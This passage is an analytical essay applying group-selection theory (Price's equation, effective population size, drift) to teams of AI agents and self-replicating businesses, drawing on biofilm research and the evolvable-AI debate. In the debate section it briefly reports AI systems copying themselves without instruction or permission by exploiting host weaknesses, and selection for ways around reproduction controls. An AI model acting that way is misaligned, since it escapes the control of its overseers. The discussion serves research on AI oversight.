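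Clarke acknowledges that having several parents is not a problem if an offspring's trait is a simple sum of its parents' contributions. Even then, having many parents leaves little variation for selection to act on. Suppose each new biofilm takes the average trait of 100 parents drawn at random. A parent that scores ten points above the rest then raises its offspring's score by a tenth of a point, and the variance among the offspring is a hundredth of that among the parents. An experimenter who bred only from the best biofilms would get a response in the first round but have almost no differences left to select from in the second.

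Clarke's argument about heredity is stronger, because the opposing evidence shows that biofilms are well integrated, not that differences between them persist. Breeding experiments also support Clarke. Salazar and Mitri, in *Can a microbial community become an evolutionary individual?*, attribute the limited success of breeding whole microbial communities to their lack of reliable heritable variation. Prieto, in *Individuality and Selection Redux*, disputes the assumption that only individuals can be units of selection, but Clarke's objection would still apply to biofilms because it is about heredity.

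Clarke leaves open Doolittle's suggestion that biofilms inherit a pattern of roles instead of particular lineages. Some bacteria recognise and bind certain other species, so the first arrivals could recruit cells that do the same chemical jobs as those in the parent biofilm. Clarke considers it an unanswered empirical question whether recruitment is precise enough for selection to act on the pattern.

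### One agent in two teams

Both fitness counts assume that groups are separate. Under collective fitness 1, the groups' totals match the population's total only if every member belongs to exactly one group. Collective fitness 2 requires being able to tell groups apart and identify each group's parents. Bourrat states the assumption in his version of Price's equation, which describes members nested in "non-overlapping collectives".

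Suppose team X consists of agents a, b and c, and team Y consists of agents c and d. Agent c checks the work of both teams. In the next round, a leaves 2 copies, b leaves 1, c leaves 6 and d leaves 1. X's members leave 9 copies in total and Y's leave 7. These totals add up to 16, although only 10 copies exist, because the 6 copies of c are counted twice.

Someone could avoid this by placing c in one team or dividing it equally between the teams. The last column of the table shows how much of the spread of c's type comes from selection between teams, calculated with Price's equation.

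| Where c counts | Copies left by X and Y | X, per member | Y, per member | Change from selection between teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in X | 9 and 1 | 3 | 1 | +5 points |
| Only in Y | 3 and 7 | 1.5 | 3.5 | +10 points |
| Half in each | 6 and 4 | 2.4 | 2.7 | +0.3 points |

Each row counts all ten copies once, but X is fitter in the first row and Y in the second. In the third, X has two and a half members and Y one and a half, so X leaves more copies in total but Y leaves more per member. In every row, the share of c's type rises from 25 percent (one agent in four) to 60 percent (six in ten). Finding out which agents are spreading therefore doesn't require looking at the teams. How c is assigned to teams affects only how much of this 35-point rise is credited to them.

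Counting offspring teams does not avoid the problem. Suppose an engineer builds a new team from copies of a, c and d. Two of these agents are in X and two are in Y, because one belongs to both. Crediting the new team to both X and Y counts it twice, while crediting it to only one ignores part of its ancestry.

### What AI teams share

Teams of AI agents share a member when a helper keeps running and takes requests from several coordinators. If each coordinator starts its own reviewer, as each script does in Anthropic's dynamic workflows, two teams that use the same reviewer prompt have two reviewers of the same type, not one shared member.

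Groups of AI agents can share memory more easily than they can share members. The 16 groups in Sumner's Bun project shared reference files and copies of the code, so they had surroundings in common more than members. One group's actions could still affect how another fared, as when agents working in the same copy erased one another's unsaved work.

Shared notes also make descent harder to trace, as the bay does for the squid. If teams X and Y write to one file, a trick that X discovers reaches the copies of both teams. The copies then no longer differ in whether they have the trick, so its collective-level heritability falls to zero, even though every copy inherited it from somewhere.

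A model used by many teams is a more extreme case. All of Sumner's agents used Claude, so counting the model as a member would mean all 16 groups shared a member. It makes more sense to count the instances as members and treat the weights as something they share, like a gene that every animal in a population carries. The model then can't explain why one team leaves more copies than another, unless some teams make better use of it.

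### Splitting an agent between teams

Biologists face a similar problem when an animal moves back and forth between two populations. The philosopher Roberta Millstein holds that the animal changes its membership each time it moves. Molter considers dividing its membership between the populations by percentage instead, based on the time it spends, the resources it consumes or the offspring it produces in each.

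If more than 57 percent of agent c belongs to X, then X has more copies per member. Below that, Y does. Which team leads can therefore depend on how c's work is measured. Suppose c handles 80 short requests for X, at 1,000 tokens each, and 20 long ones for Y, at 6,000 tokens each. By requests, 80 percent of c belongs to X, which then has 2.8 copies per member against Y's 1.8. By tokens, only 40 percent belongs to X, and Y leads by 2.9 to 2.3. Either measure can be right, depending on the question, but an engineer who chose between them after seeing the scores could make either team win.

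Counting a shared member as a fraction in each of its groups is harmless if every member is shared to the same extent. In the small-group simulation by Willis and colleagues, every agent played in four groups per generation, so counting it as a quarter of a member in each gives the right total and favours no group. Fractions can favour some groups when agent teams share one busy helper, because the helper is shared more than the other members.

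Molter himself treats membership as all-or-nothing when asking what selection acts on. He thinks a percentage can describe how a wandering animal's influence is split between two places, but the animal still counts as one individual because it belongs to the larger population that includes both. Likewise, c is one agent in the population of all the agents and leaves six copies there, however it divides its working time.

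### Counting partners instead of groups

Another remedy is to ignore team boundaries and record who works with whom. Godfrey-Smith (2006) distinguishes populations divided into separate groups from populations where individuals interact with their neighbours without group boundaries. Clarke thinks that many biofilms are the second type. Each cell may have its own set of partners, so any division into groups would be arbitrary. She recommends methods, such as contextual analysis, that measure the fitness of individual cells and include their neighbours among its causes.

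In the example, the regression would now use the average of an agent's partners instead of its group's average. Suppose c is careful and the other agents are not. Half of a's partners are careful, since a works with b and c, and the same is true of b. All of d's partners are careful, because d works only with c, and none of c's are. A researcher could estimate how many copies an agent gains from being careful and how many from having careful partners. The estimates would require far more than four agents, but c would count only once, with its six copies, and nobody would have to decide which team it belongs to.

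Describing a population without groups may lose less information than it seems to. *Individualist and multi-level perspectives on selection in structured populations* (2002) proves mathematical equivalences between models that give groups a fitness and models that do not. *Kin selection, group selection, and the varieties of population structure* (Birch 2018) treats the difference between kin selection and group selection as a matter of degree in how a population is structured. This suggests that if two teams of twenty share one helper, the team is still a useful unit, and one can check whether assigning the helper to the other team changes the result. If most agents work for several coordinators, a record of each agent's partners will be more reliable than a list of teams.

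Partner records contain no offspring groups, so they can replace collective fitness 1 but not collective fitness 2. Doolittle's idea about biofilms offers a way to keep collective fitness 2, since a pattern of roles can have descendants even if different individuals fill the roles. In a biofilm, such a pattern would depend on bacteria that recruit the right partners. An agent team's template records the pattern, so if X and Y have separate templates that each call for a checker, an engineer can count the teams launched from each template even while c does the checking for both.

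The templates still overlap if both refer to the same file for the checker's prompt. A change to that file then reaches both lineages, like a gene that passes between species in a biofilm. Clarke points out that such transfers make cells alike only in the transferred trait. X and Y would likewise become more alike in how they check work, but they could still differ in everything else, and selection could act on those differences.

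### Treating the shared agent as surroundings

The simplest remedy is to leave c out of both teams and treat it as part of their environment, as seawater is for the squid. X then has two members with three copies between them, and Y has one member with one copy. X is fitter, with 1.5 copies per member to Y's 1. But this comparison covers only four of the ten copies and leaves out c, the agent that spread most.

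Ereshefsky and Pedroso reject a similar proposal for biofilms, that each species is merely part of the others' environment. They argue that the species exchange too many genes and depend on one another too closely for that. For agents, it matters whether the teams affect which versions of the helper survive. A search tool that stays the same whatever the teams do can count as part of their environment. But if engineers keep the version of c that is most useful to X and Y, c is evolving in response to the teams and needs its own record alongside theirs.

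Leaving c out can also make the two counts agree when they otherwise would not. Suppose an engineer launches X twice more and all three teams use the original c. The number of teams triples, and the total number of agents of types a and b also triples, from two to six. With c included, the number of agents rises from three to seven, or only about 2.3 times.

Bourrat's argument that the two counts must be connected applies only to groups made up entirely of the members being counted. If a group contains anything else, the counts describe partly different things, and he calls the relation between them contingent. This happens whenever a team includes a shared helper, c, but the analyst counts only a and b. If c can serve only three teams, a fourth launch of X will fail or have to wait, and the records of a and b will not show why.

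## Businesses that could copy themselves: how many groups make a population?

A team that relies on a shared helper can multiply only until the helper reaches its capacity. Copying the helper too, along with everything else the team needs, would come close to copying a whole business. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* (2026), Schönfeldt proposes that businesses of people and AI agents could soon replicate in this way and form lines of descent. The paper is a short theoretical abstract with no data or mathematical model, and Schönfeldt describes the results as preliminary. Even if the proposal is right, there would have to be enough of these businesses for the better ones to win by more than luck.

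### From one business to two

Schönfeldt calls such a business a Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisation, or RACIO. On this account, an evolutionary transition in individuality has three parts: the units become bound together, their groups form lines of parents and offspring, and the members grow more dependent on one another, which makes belonging to a group an advantage. Schönfeldt argues that a RACIO could have all three, in roughly these steps.

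| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| Most organisations do not replicate regularly | Stated as fact, without figures |
| The reason is the cost of training people and transferring a structure | Plausible but not measured |
| AI agents can copy their own source code | Reported for single AI systems |
| The copies carry over the organisation's structure and knowledge | Assumed |
| New recruits fill the jobs that still need people | Ordinary practice |
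| Offspring businesses inherit the differences that affect success | Assumed |
| Mixed businesses outcompete all-human ones | Assumed, once agents are advanced enough |
| Members do better inside the business than they could outside | Assumed |
| Selection among businesses turns their members into parts of a new individual | The conclusion, by analogy with biology |

The second and fifth steps conflict. If replication is expensive because people have to be trained, a business that must recruit and train people for every copy still bears much of that cost. A business that needs hardly any people would be cheap to copy, but its offspring would hardly be a union of humans and AI.

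Employees also complicate the count of members. Suppose a business with four employees and 30 agents opens two branches of the same size. It now has 90 agents, and the new ones descend from the old. It also has twelve employees, but the eight new ones came from the labour market, as a young squid's bacteria come from the bay. Schönfeldt expects a competitive advantage to raise the evolutionary fitness of the individuals inside the business. That makes sense for the agents, which leave more copies. Employees of a successful firm may earn more, but nobody has shown that they leave more descendants.

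Recruits also make offspring businesses less like their parents. If agents and their instructions account for half of the variance in profit between businesses, and staff and luck account for the rest, the offspring of a business that earns ten points above the average will earn about five points above the average.

In a line of descent, copies are themselves copied, along with any changes they have made. Franchises have opened branches from a manual for decades, but they generally don't form such lines, because head office usually opens the branches, and a branch that improves the recipe rarely founds others that inherit the improvement.

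Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes major transitions that change how living things store and transmit information from those that also create a new unit of selection at a higher level. A firm whose know-how sits in files that anyone can copy has changed how it transmits information. It becomes a unit of selection only if firms multiply at different rates and pass on the traits that cause the difference.

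### Breeders, ecosystems and whole teams

Schönfeldt's businesses would replicate without anyone intending a transition. A dispute over whether AI in general will evolve under human control began in April 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, as very simple digital systems already have.

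They do not think breeding is safe either. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which did not affect the farmers' control of the herd, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may affect their control of the AI. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the team also warns that any imperfect control on reproduction will select most strongly for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

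The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS in July 2026. *The Selfish Machine?*, which he had written earlier with Friederich, disputes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. According to its abstract, which appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an evolutionary process becomes less typically Darwinian the more that intelligent agents steer it. On this view, AI is domesticated, and its breeders can select for docility. Boudry agrees that AI reproducing in the wild without supervision would be dangerous, and he supports banning it.

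The two sides disagree most sharply about openly shared templates. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes Müller and his co-authors, who point out that agent templates are easy to copy and modify, and that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which ones spread. They think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry replies that humans are still doing the selecting, even if there are many of them, just as thousands of farmers with different tastes produced the medieval crop varieties. Boudry adds that a diversity of breeders makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type.

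*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. It also cites preprints in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or without permission by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged only by appearance and behaviour for millennia. That is true, but a bad dog harms the people near it, whereas thousands of copies of an AI system can fail in the same way at once.

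Neither side says much about groups. Müller and colleagues interpret the trend through the theory of major transitions, but Szathmáry warns of AI replacing or dominating humans, which would be one lineage displacing another. In Schönfeldt's proposal, by contrast, people and agents become parts of the same unit. The cases of self-copying also concern single systems. An agent that copies itself to another machine adds a member, and it founds a new group only if it rebuilds its whole team there.

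Boudry comes closest to the question when he quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who describes AI products built from dozens of models that start on demand and coordinate with "no persistent, unified entity". Drexler also argues that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems. His description fits the running agents, which stop when the job ends, but it leaves out the template, which remains. An engineer who scores five teams, deletes four of their templates and copies the fifth has selected among whole systems, even if each team ran only briefly.

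The distinction between breeder and ecosystem also leaves out whether a breeder selects individual agents or whole teams. A breeder who scores agents one at a time may spread those that do well at their teammates' expense, while one who scores whole teams, as Muir did with cages of hens, takes that harm into account. Two equally attentive breeders could therefore produce very different agents.

### Luck among a hundred teams

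Whoever does the selecting, a few lucky groups can leave most of the offspring. This causes group-level drift, and the effective number of collectives measures its strength. To calculate that number, let N be the number of groups in each round and V the variance in how many offspring groups each one leaves, with an average of one. Pick two groups at random from the new round. The chance that they have the same parent is V/(N − 1). In an idealised population, where every new group picks its parent at random, that chance is one divided by the number of groups. Setting the two equal gives

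effective number ≈ (N − 1)/V

Suppose 100 agent teams compete, and by luck five of them leave 20 copies each while the other 95 leave none. The average is one copy per team. The average of the squares is 5 × 400/100 = 20, and subtracting the square of the average leaves a variance of 19. The effective number of teams is 99/19, or about 5.2. Counting siblings directly gives the same result. Each new team has 19 siblings among the other 99, so two random teams share a parent with probability 19/99, or about 19 percent, and the inverse of that probability is the effective number.

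Real experiments can have effective numbers this small. In the block of bacterial mats, seven of eight lineages died and the survivor filled every vial, so the variance was 7 and the effective number was 7/7, or one. In the cress treatments, Goodnight kept three of his nine populations at random and started three new ones from each, so the variance was 2 and the effective number was four.

The next table applies the formula to other ways of filling 100 places, assuming that luck alone determines the parents. The last column is one divided by the effective number. A heritable advantage must exceed roughly this value for selection to outweigh drift.

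| How the 100 new teams arise | Variance | Effective number | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team leaves 100 copies | 99 | 1 | None is enough |
| Five teams leave 20 copies each | 19 | 5.2 | 19% |
| Ten teams leave 10 copies each | 9 | 11 | 9% |
| Each new team picks a parent at random | about 1 | 100 | 1% |

The last row shows even copying in the usual sense, where every team has the same chance of being a parent, though some leave two or three copies and others none. If every team left exactly one copy, the variance would be zero and there would be no drift, but also no selection.

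The threshold is a rule of thumb and not a cliff. Suppose half of the teams start with a better template, which multiplies its expected number of copies by 1 + s each round. A standard approximation from population genetics puts its chance of eventually taking over at

1/(1 + e^(−s × effective number))

| Advantage of the better template (s) | Five teams leave 20 copies each | Each new team picks a parent at random |
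|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 51% | 73% |
| 5% | 56% | 99% |
| 19% | 73% | Nearly 100% |

With five parents a round, a template that is 5 percent better has only a slightly better than even chance of winning. A new template has worse odds because it starts rare. If ten of the 100 teams use it and the five parents are chosen at random, it disappears in the first round 58 percent of the time. If each new team picks its own parent instead, the chance of losing the template in one round is about 1 in 38,000.

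Drift also reduces the variation that selection needs. Takeuchi, Mitarai and Kaneko (2020), in *A scaling law of multilevel evolution*, use the rule that drawing M members at random lowers the variance of a trait by a fraction 1/M. The same rule holds for groups if M is replaced by the effective number of groups. After ten rounds, about 90 percent of the original variation is left if the effective number is 100, but only 12 percent if it is 5.2.

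### When the winners earned it

The formula covers only the variance due to chance. The same counts, five teams with 20 copies each, could also arise because those five had better templates. Most of the variance would then be due to selection, so an effective number of five does not prove that luck caused the outcome. Luck here includes anything the copies do not inherit, such as an easy client or a manager who liked one team's name.

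One way to tell selection from chance is to check whether the winners share something heritable. Suppose 20 of the 100 teams share a template and all five winners come from those 20. Chance would produce this about once in 4,900 rounds, so the template, or something that goes with it, almost certainly helped. If the winners came from five unrelated templates, one round would not be enough to tell. An engineer could relaunch all 100 teams from their templates and see whether the same five won again, or run a neutral version, as Pilgrim and colleagues did with their market.

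Most teams that get copied will have scored well through a mixture of luck and merit. In the earlier example of five scored teams, heritability was 0.4 and the standard deviation of the scores was 14 points. If 100 teams had scores like these, spread along a bell curve, the five best would be about two standard deviations above the average, and the breeder's equation predicts that their copies would beat the original average by about 11 points. That is a large gain for one round, but the 100 teams would then share at most five templates, and an engineer could choose only among those five in the second round unless someone altered them first. Copying the best 20 teams five times each would raise the average by less at first, about 8 points, but keep four times as many templates.

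### Suppliers, updates and a single decision-maker

A company that installs its best-scoring template in all 100 places has an effective number of one, as in the first row of the table above. If that template scored well partly by luck, all the company's future teams will descend from a template chosen partly by luck. Müller and his co-authors, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, recommend that the reproduction of AI systems remain under centralised human control, and that this control be absolute and complete. Losing competing lineages may be acceptable for their purpose, which is to prevent selection from escaping its breeders' control. But with one decision-maker, a harmful template that passes the tests has no competitors, whereas Boudry's many breeders would probably have kept some alternatives alive. A central controller could avoid this by deliberately keeping several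 lineages.

Model updates can temporarily shrink the effective number of teams. Suppose 100 teams copy one another evenly for nine rounds. In a tenth round, a new model breaks most of their templates, and engineers rebuild all 100 teams from the five that still work. Unless the surviving templates are also the better ones, this round removes as much variation by chance as about 21 ordinary rounds. Over the ten rounds, the population keeps 74 percent of its variation instead of 90 percent, about as much as if it had had 33 teams throughout. Updates that reached teams at different times over a year, rather than all at once, would leave some templates untouched while engineers repaired others.

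The formula can miss dependence on a few suppliers altogether. Suppose 120 teams run on four suppliers' models, 30 on each, and teams on the same model have similar templates because engineers wrote them to suit it. One supplier withdraws its model for reasons unrelated to the teams. Its 30 teams disappear, and copies of 30 other teams, ten from each remaining supplier, replace them. Thirty teams have left no successor, 60 have left one and 30 have left two. The variance in the number of successors is only 0.5, and the formula gives an effective number of 238, about twice the number of teams.

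Yet one round has removed a quarter of the teams, along with everything distinctive about their templates. Each supplier's style of template had a one in four chance of falling from 25 percent to zero, and otherwise rose to a third. Chance changes the shares by that much in an idealised population of nine teams. The formula goes wrong because it assumes that chance affects teams regardless of type. When a supplier's decision affects every team of one type at once, the number of suppliers matters more than the number of teams.

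We would need data on which models real agent teams use to know how concentrated their suppliers are. The experiments already described show how easily a small group of agents can all depend on one supplier. Every agent that translated Bun ran on Claude, and so did all 20 agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market.

### Larger groups, faster mutation

The size of the groups matters as well as their number. With 6,400 agents, a company could run 1,600 teams of four or 100 teams of 64. Because there are fewer of the larger teams, drift among them is stronger, and more evolution can also happen inside each one. Takeuchi and colleagues studied evolution inside groups in simulations of 500,000 members, each with a heritable degree of altruism that slows its own copying and speeds its group's. A group that grows beyond a maximum size, n, splits at random into two, and a group that loses all its members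 disappears. A new member's altruism differs from its parent's with probability m. Members never move between groups.

They write the change in average altruism with the first-kind version of Price's equation, so the model counts members even though its groups divide and die out. When selection is weak, altruism neither rises nor falls if

s_a × v_a = s_w × v_w

Suppose an extra unit of altruism raises a group's fitness by 2 percent and lowers the member's own fitness by 1 percent. Selection among groups then balances selection within groups when the variance in altruism within groups is twice the variance among them.

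Both larger groups and more frequent mutation favour cheats. A large group loses less of its internal variation to chance, and mutation keeps adding more, so selection inside the group has more to act on. The variance among groups hardly depends on group size in this model. Large groups drift apart more slowly for a given amount of internal variation, but they have more of it, and the two effects cancel. At the point of balance, Takeuchi and colleagues find that

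n × m^α = constant

The exponent α determines how much rarer mutations must become to compensate for larger groups. If groups become ten times larger, mutations must become ten times rarer when α is 1, a hundred times rarer when α is one half, and a thousand times rarer when α is one third. When α is zero, no reduction in the mutation rate can compensate for larger groups.

In earlier simulations of protocells, α was about one half. In the newer ones, it depends on the trait and on how strong selection is. As selection weakens, α falls towards 0 for a trait that varies by degrees and rises towards 1 for a trait that a member either has or lacks. The second result matches an older one by the geneticist Motoo Kimura. This is because mutations that switch altruism on or off push each group towards an even mixture, which makes the groups alike, while mutations that nudge a trait up or down at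 random push groups in no particular direction.

Takeuchi and colleagues leave testing the law in evolutionary experiments to future research, and they intend the model to describe only short-term evolution. Applying the law to AI also requires that members multiply at different rates inside their groups. This does not happen in a team launched from a fixed template, because the script sets the number of writers and reviewers. The law could apply to a RACIO in which agents start helpers like themselves and a new branch inherits the resulting mixture. Agents that started unnecessary helpers would then spread inside each branch while lowering its profits.

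An instruction to start extra helpers is either in an agent's prompt or absent, so it resembles Takeuchi and colleagues' on-or-off trait. With weak selection, a business ten times larger would need about a tenth as many copying changes to keep such agents in check. Copying agents exactly is easy, but Schönfeldt's agents also learn from the people they work with. If the copies inherit what the agents learned, the learning acts as a high rate of non-random mutation, which makes it harder for large businesses to keep such agents in check.

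### Which teams belong to the same population?

Calculating an effective number of groups requires a count of groups, and there seems to be no published count of the agent teams now in use. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* reports that OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents, gained its first 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks of its launch in late 2025 and had 240,000 by early 2026. The article presents this growth as a sign of fast adoption. But a star is a bookmark, and a user who adds one may run no agents or a hundred. Even a count of installations would mostly count individual agents rather than teams, because the article classes OpenClaw among single-agent systems.

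Counting the teams would not be enough either, because teams belong to the same population only if copies of one can replace another. Selection does not require competition for resources, as in Lewontin's example of bacteria growing in surplus broth. But when the number of places is fixed, drift and selection depend on which teams can fill them.

| Teams | What they compete for |
|---|---|
| Five customer-service teams in one company, where an engineer replaces the worst with a copy of the best | Places in that company |
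| A customer-service team and a code-review team in the same company | The computing budget, but neither can do the other's job |
| Translation teams at two firms with the same clients | Clients, though the losing firm keeps its own template unless it closes or copies the winner's |
| Templates in a public library for the same job | Users' choices, wherever the users work |

Suppose 1,000 companies each run five customer-service teams and never exchange templates. There are 5,000 teams in total, but a better template can spread only among the five in its own company, so the relevant population is five. Even with random copying, an advantage has to exceed about 20 percent to outweigh drift in a population that small. If all 1,000 companies took their templates from one public library, the population could approach 5,000, provided that they did not all download the most popular template.

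Schönfeldt's businesses would usually compete for customers. A copied bakery and a copied law firm would not compete for the same customers, though they might compete for computing power if it became scarce. Two copies of the same business in the same town compete with each other more directly than with anyone else, so a successful parent may leave offspring that take each other's customers. In the first years there would probably be few RACIOs of any one kind. Among six that copied one another at random, a better way of running the business would need an advantage of about 17 percent before selection clearly favoured it.

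Regulation could produce better numbers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to govern without measurable thresholds. To judge whether a system can become a lineage, they would assess five properties of the whole system around a model: whether it can create new instances, whether prompts, memories or tools persist and pass on, how these vary, what selects among them, and what access the system has to the outside world. They would therefore require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of prompts, memory states, tool libraries and deployment settings.

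These records would show each team's parent, which is most of the information needed to estimate the variance. They would also have to include the teams that left no copies. In the example of 100 teams, an auditor who saw only the successful lineages would find five parents with 20 copies each, calculate a variance of zero, and conclude that there had been no drift.
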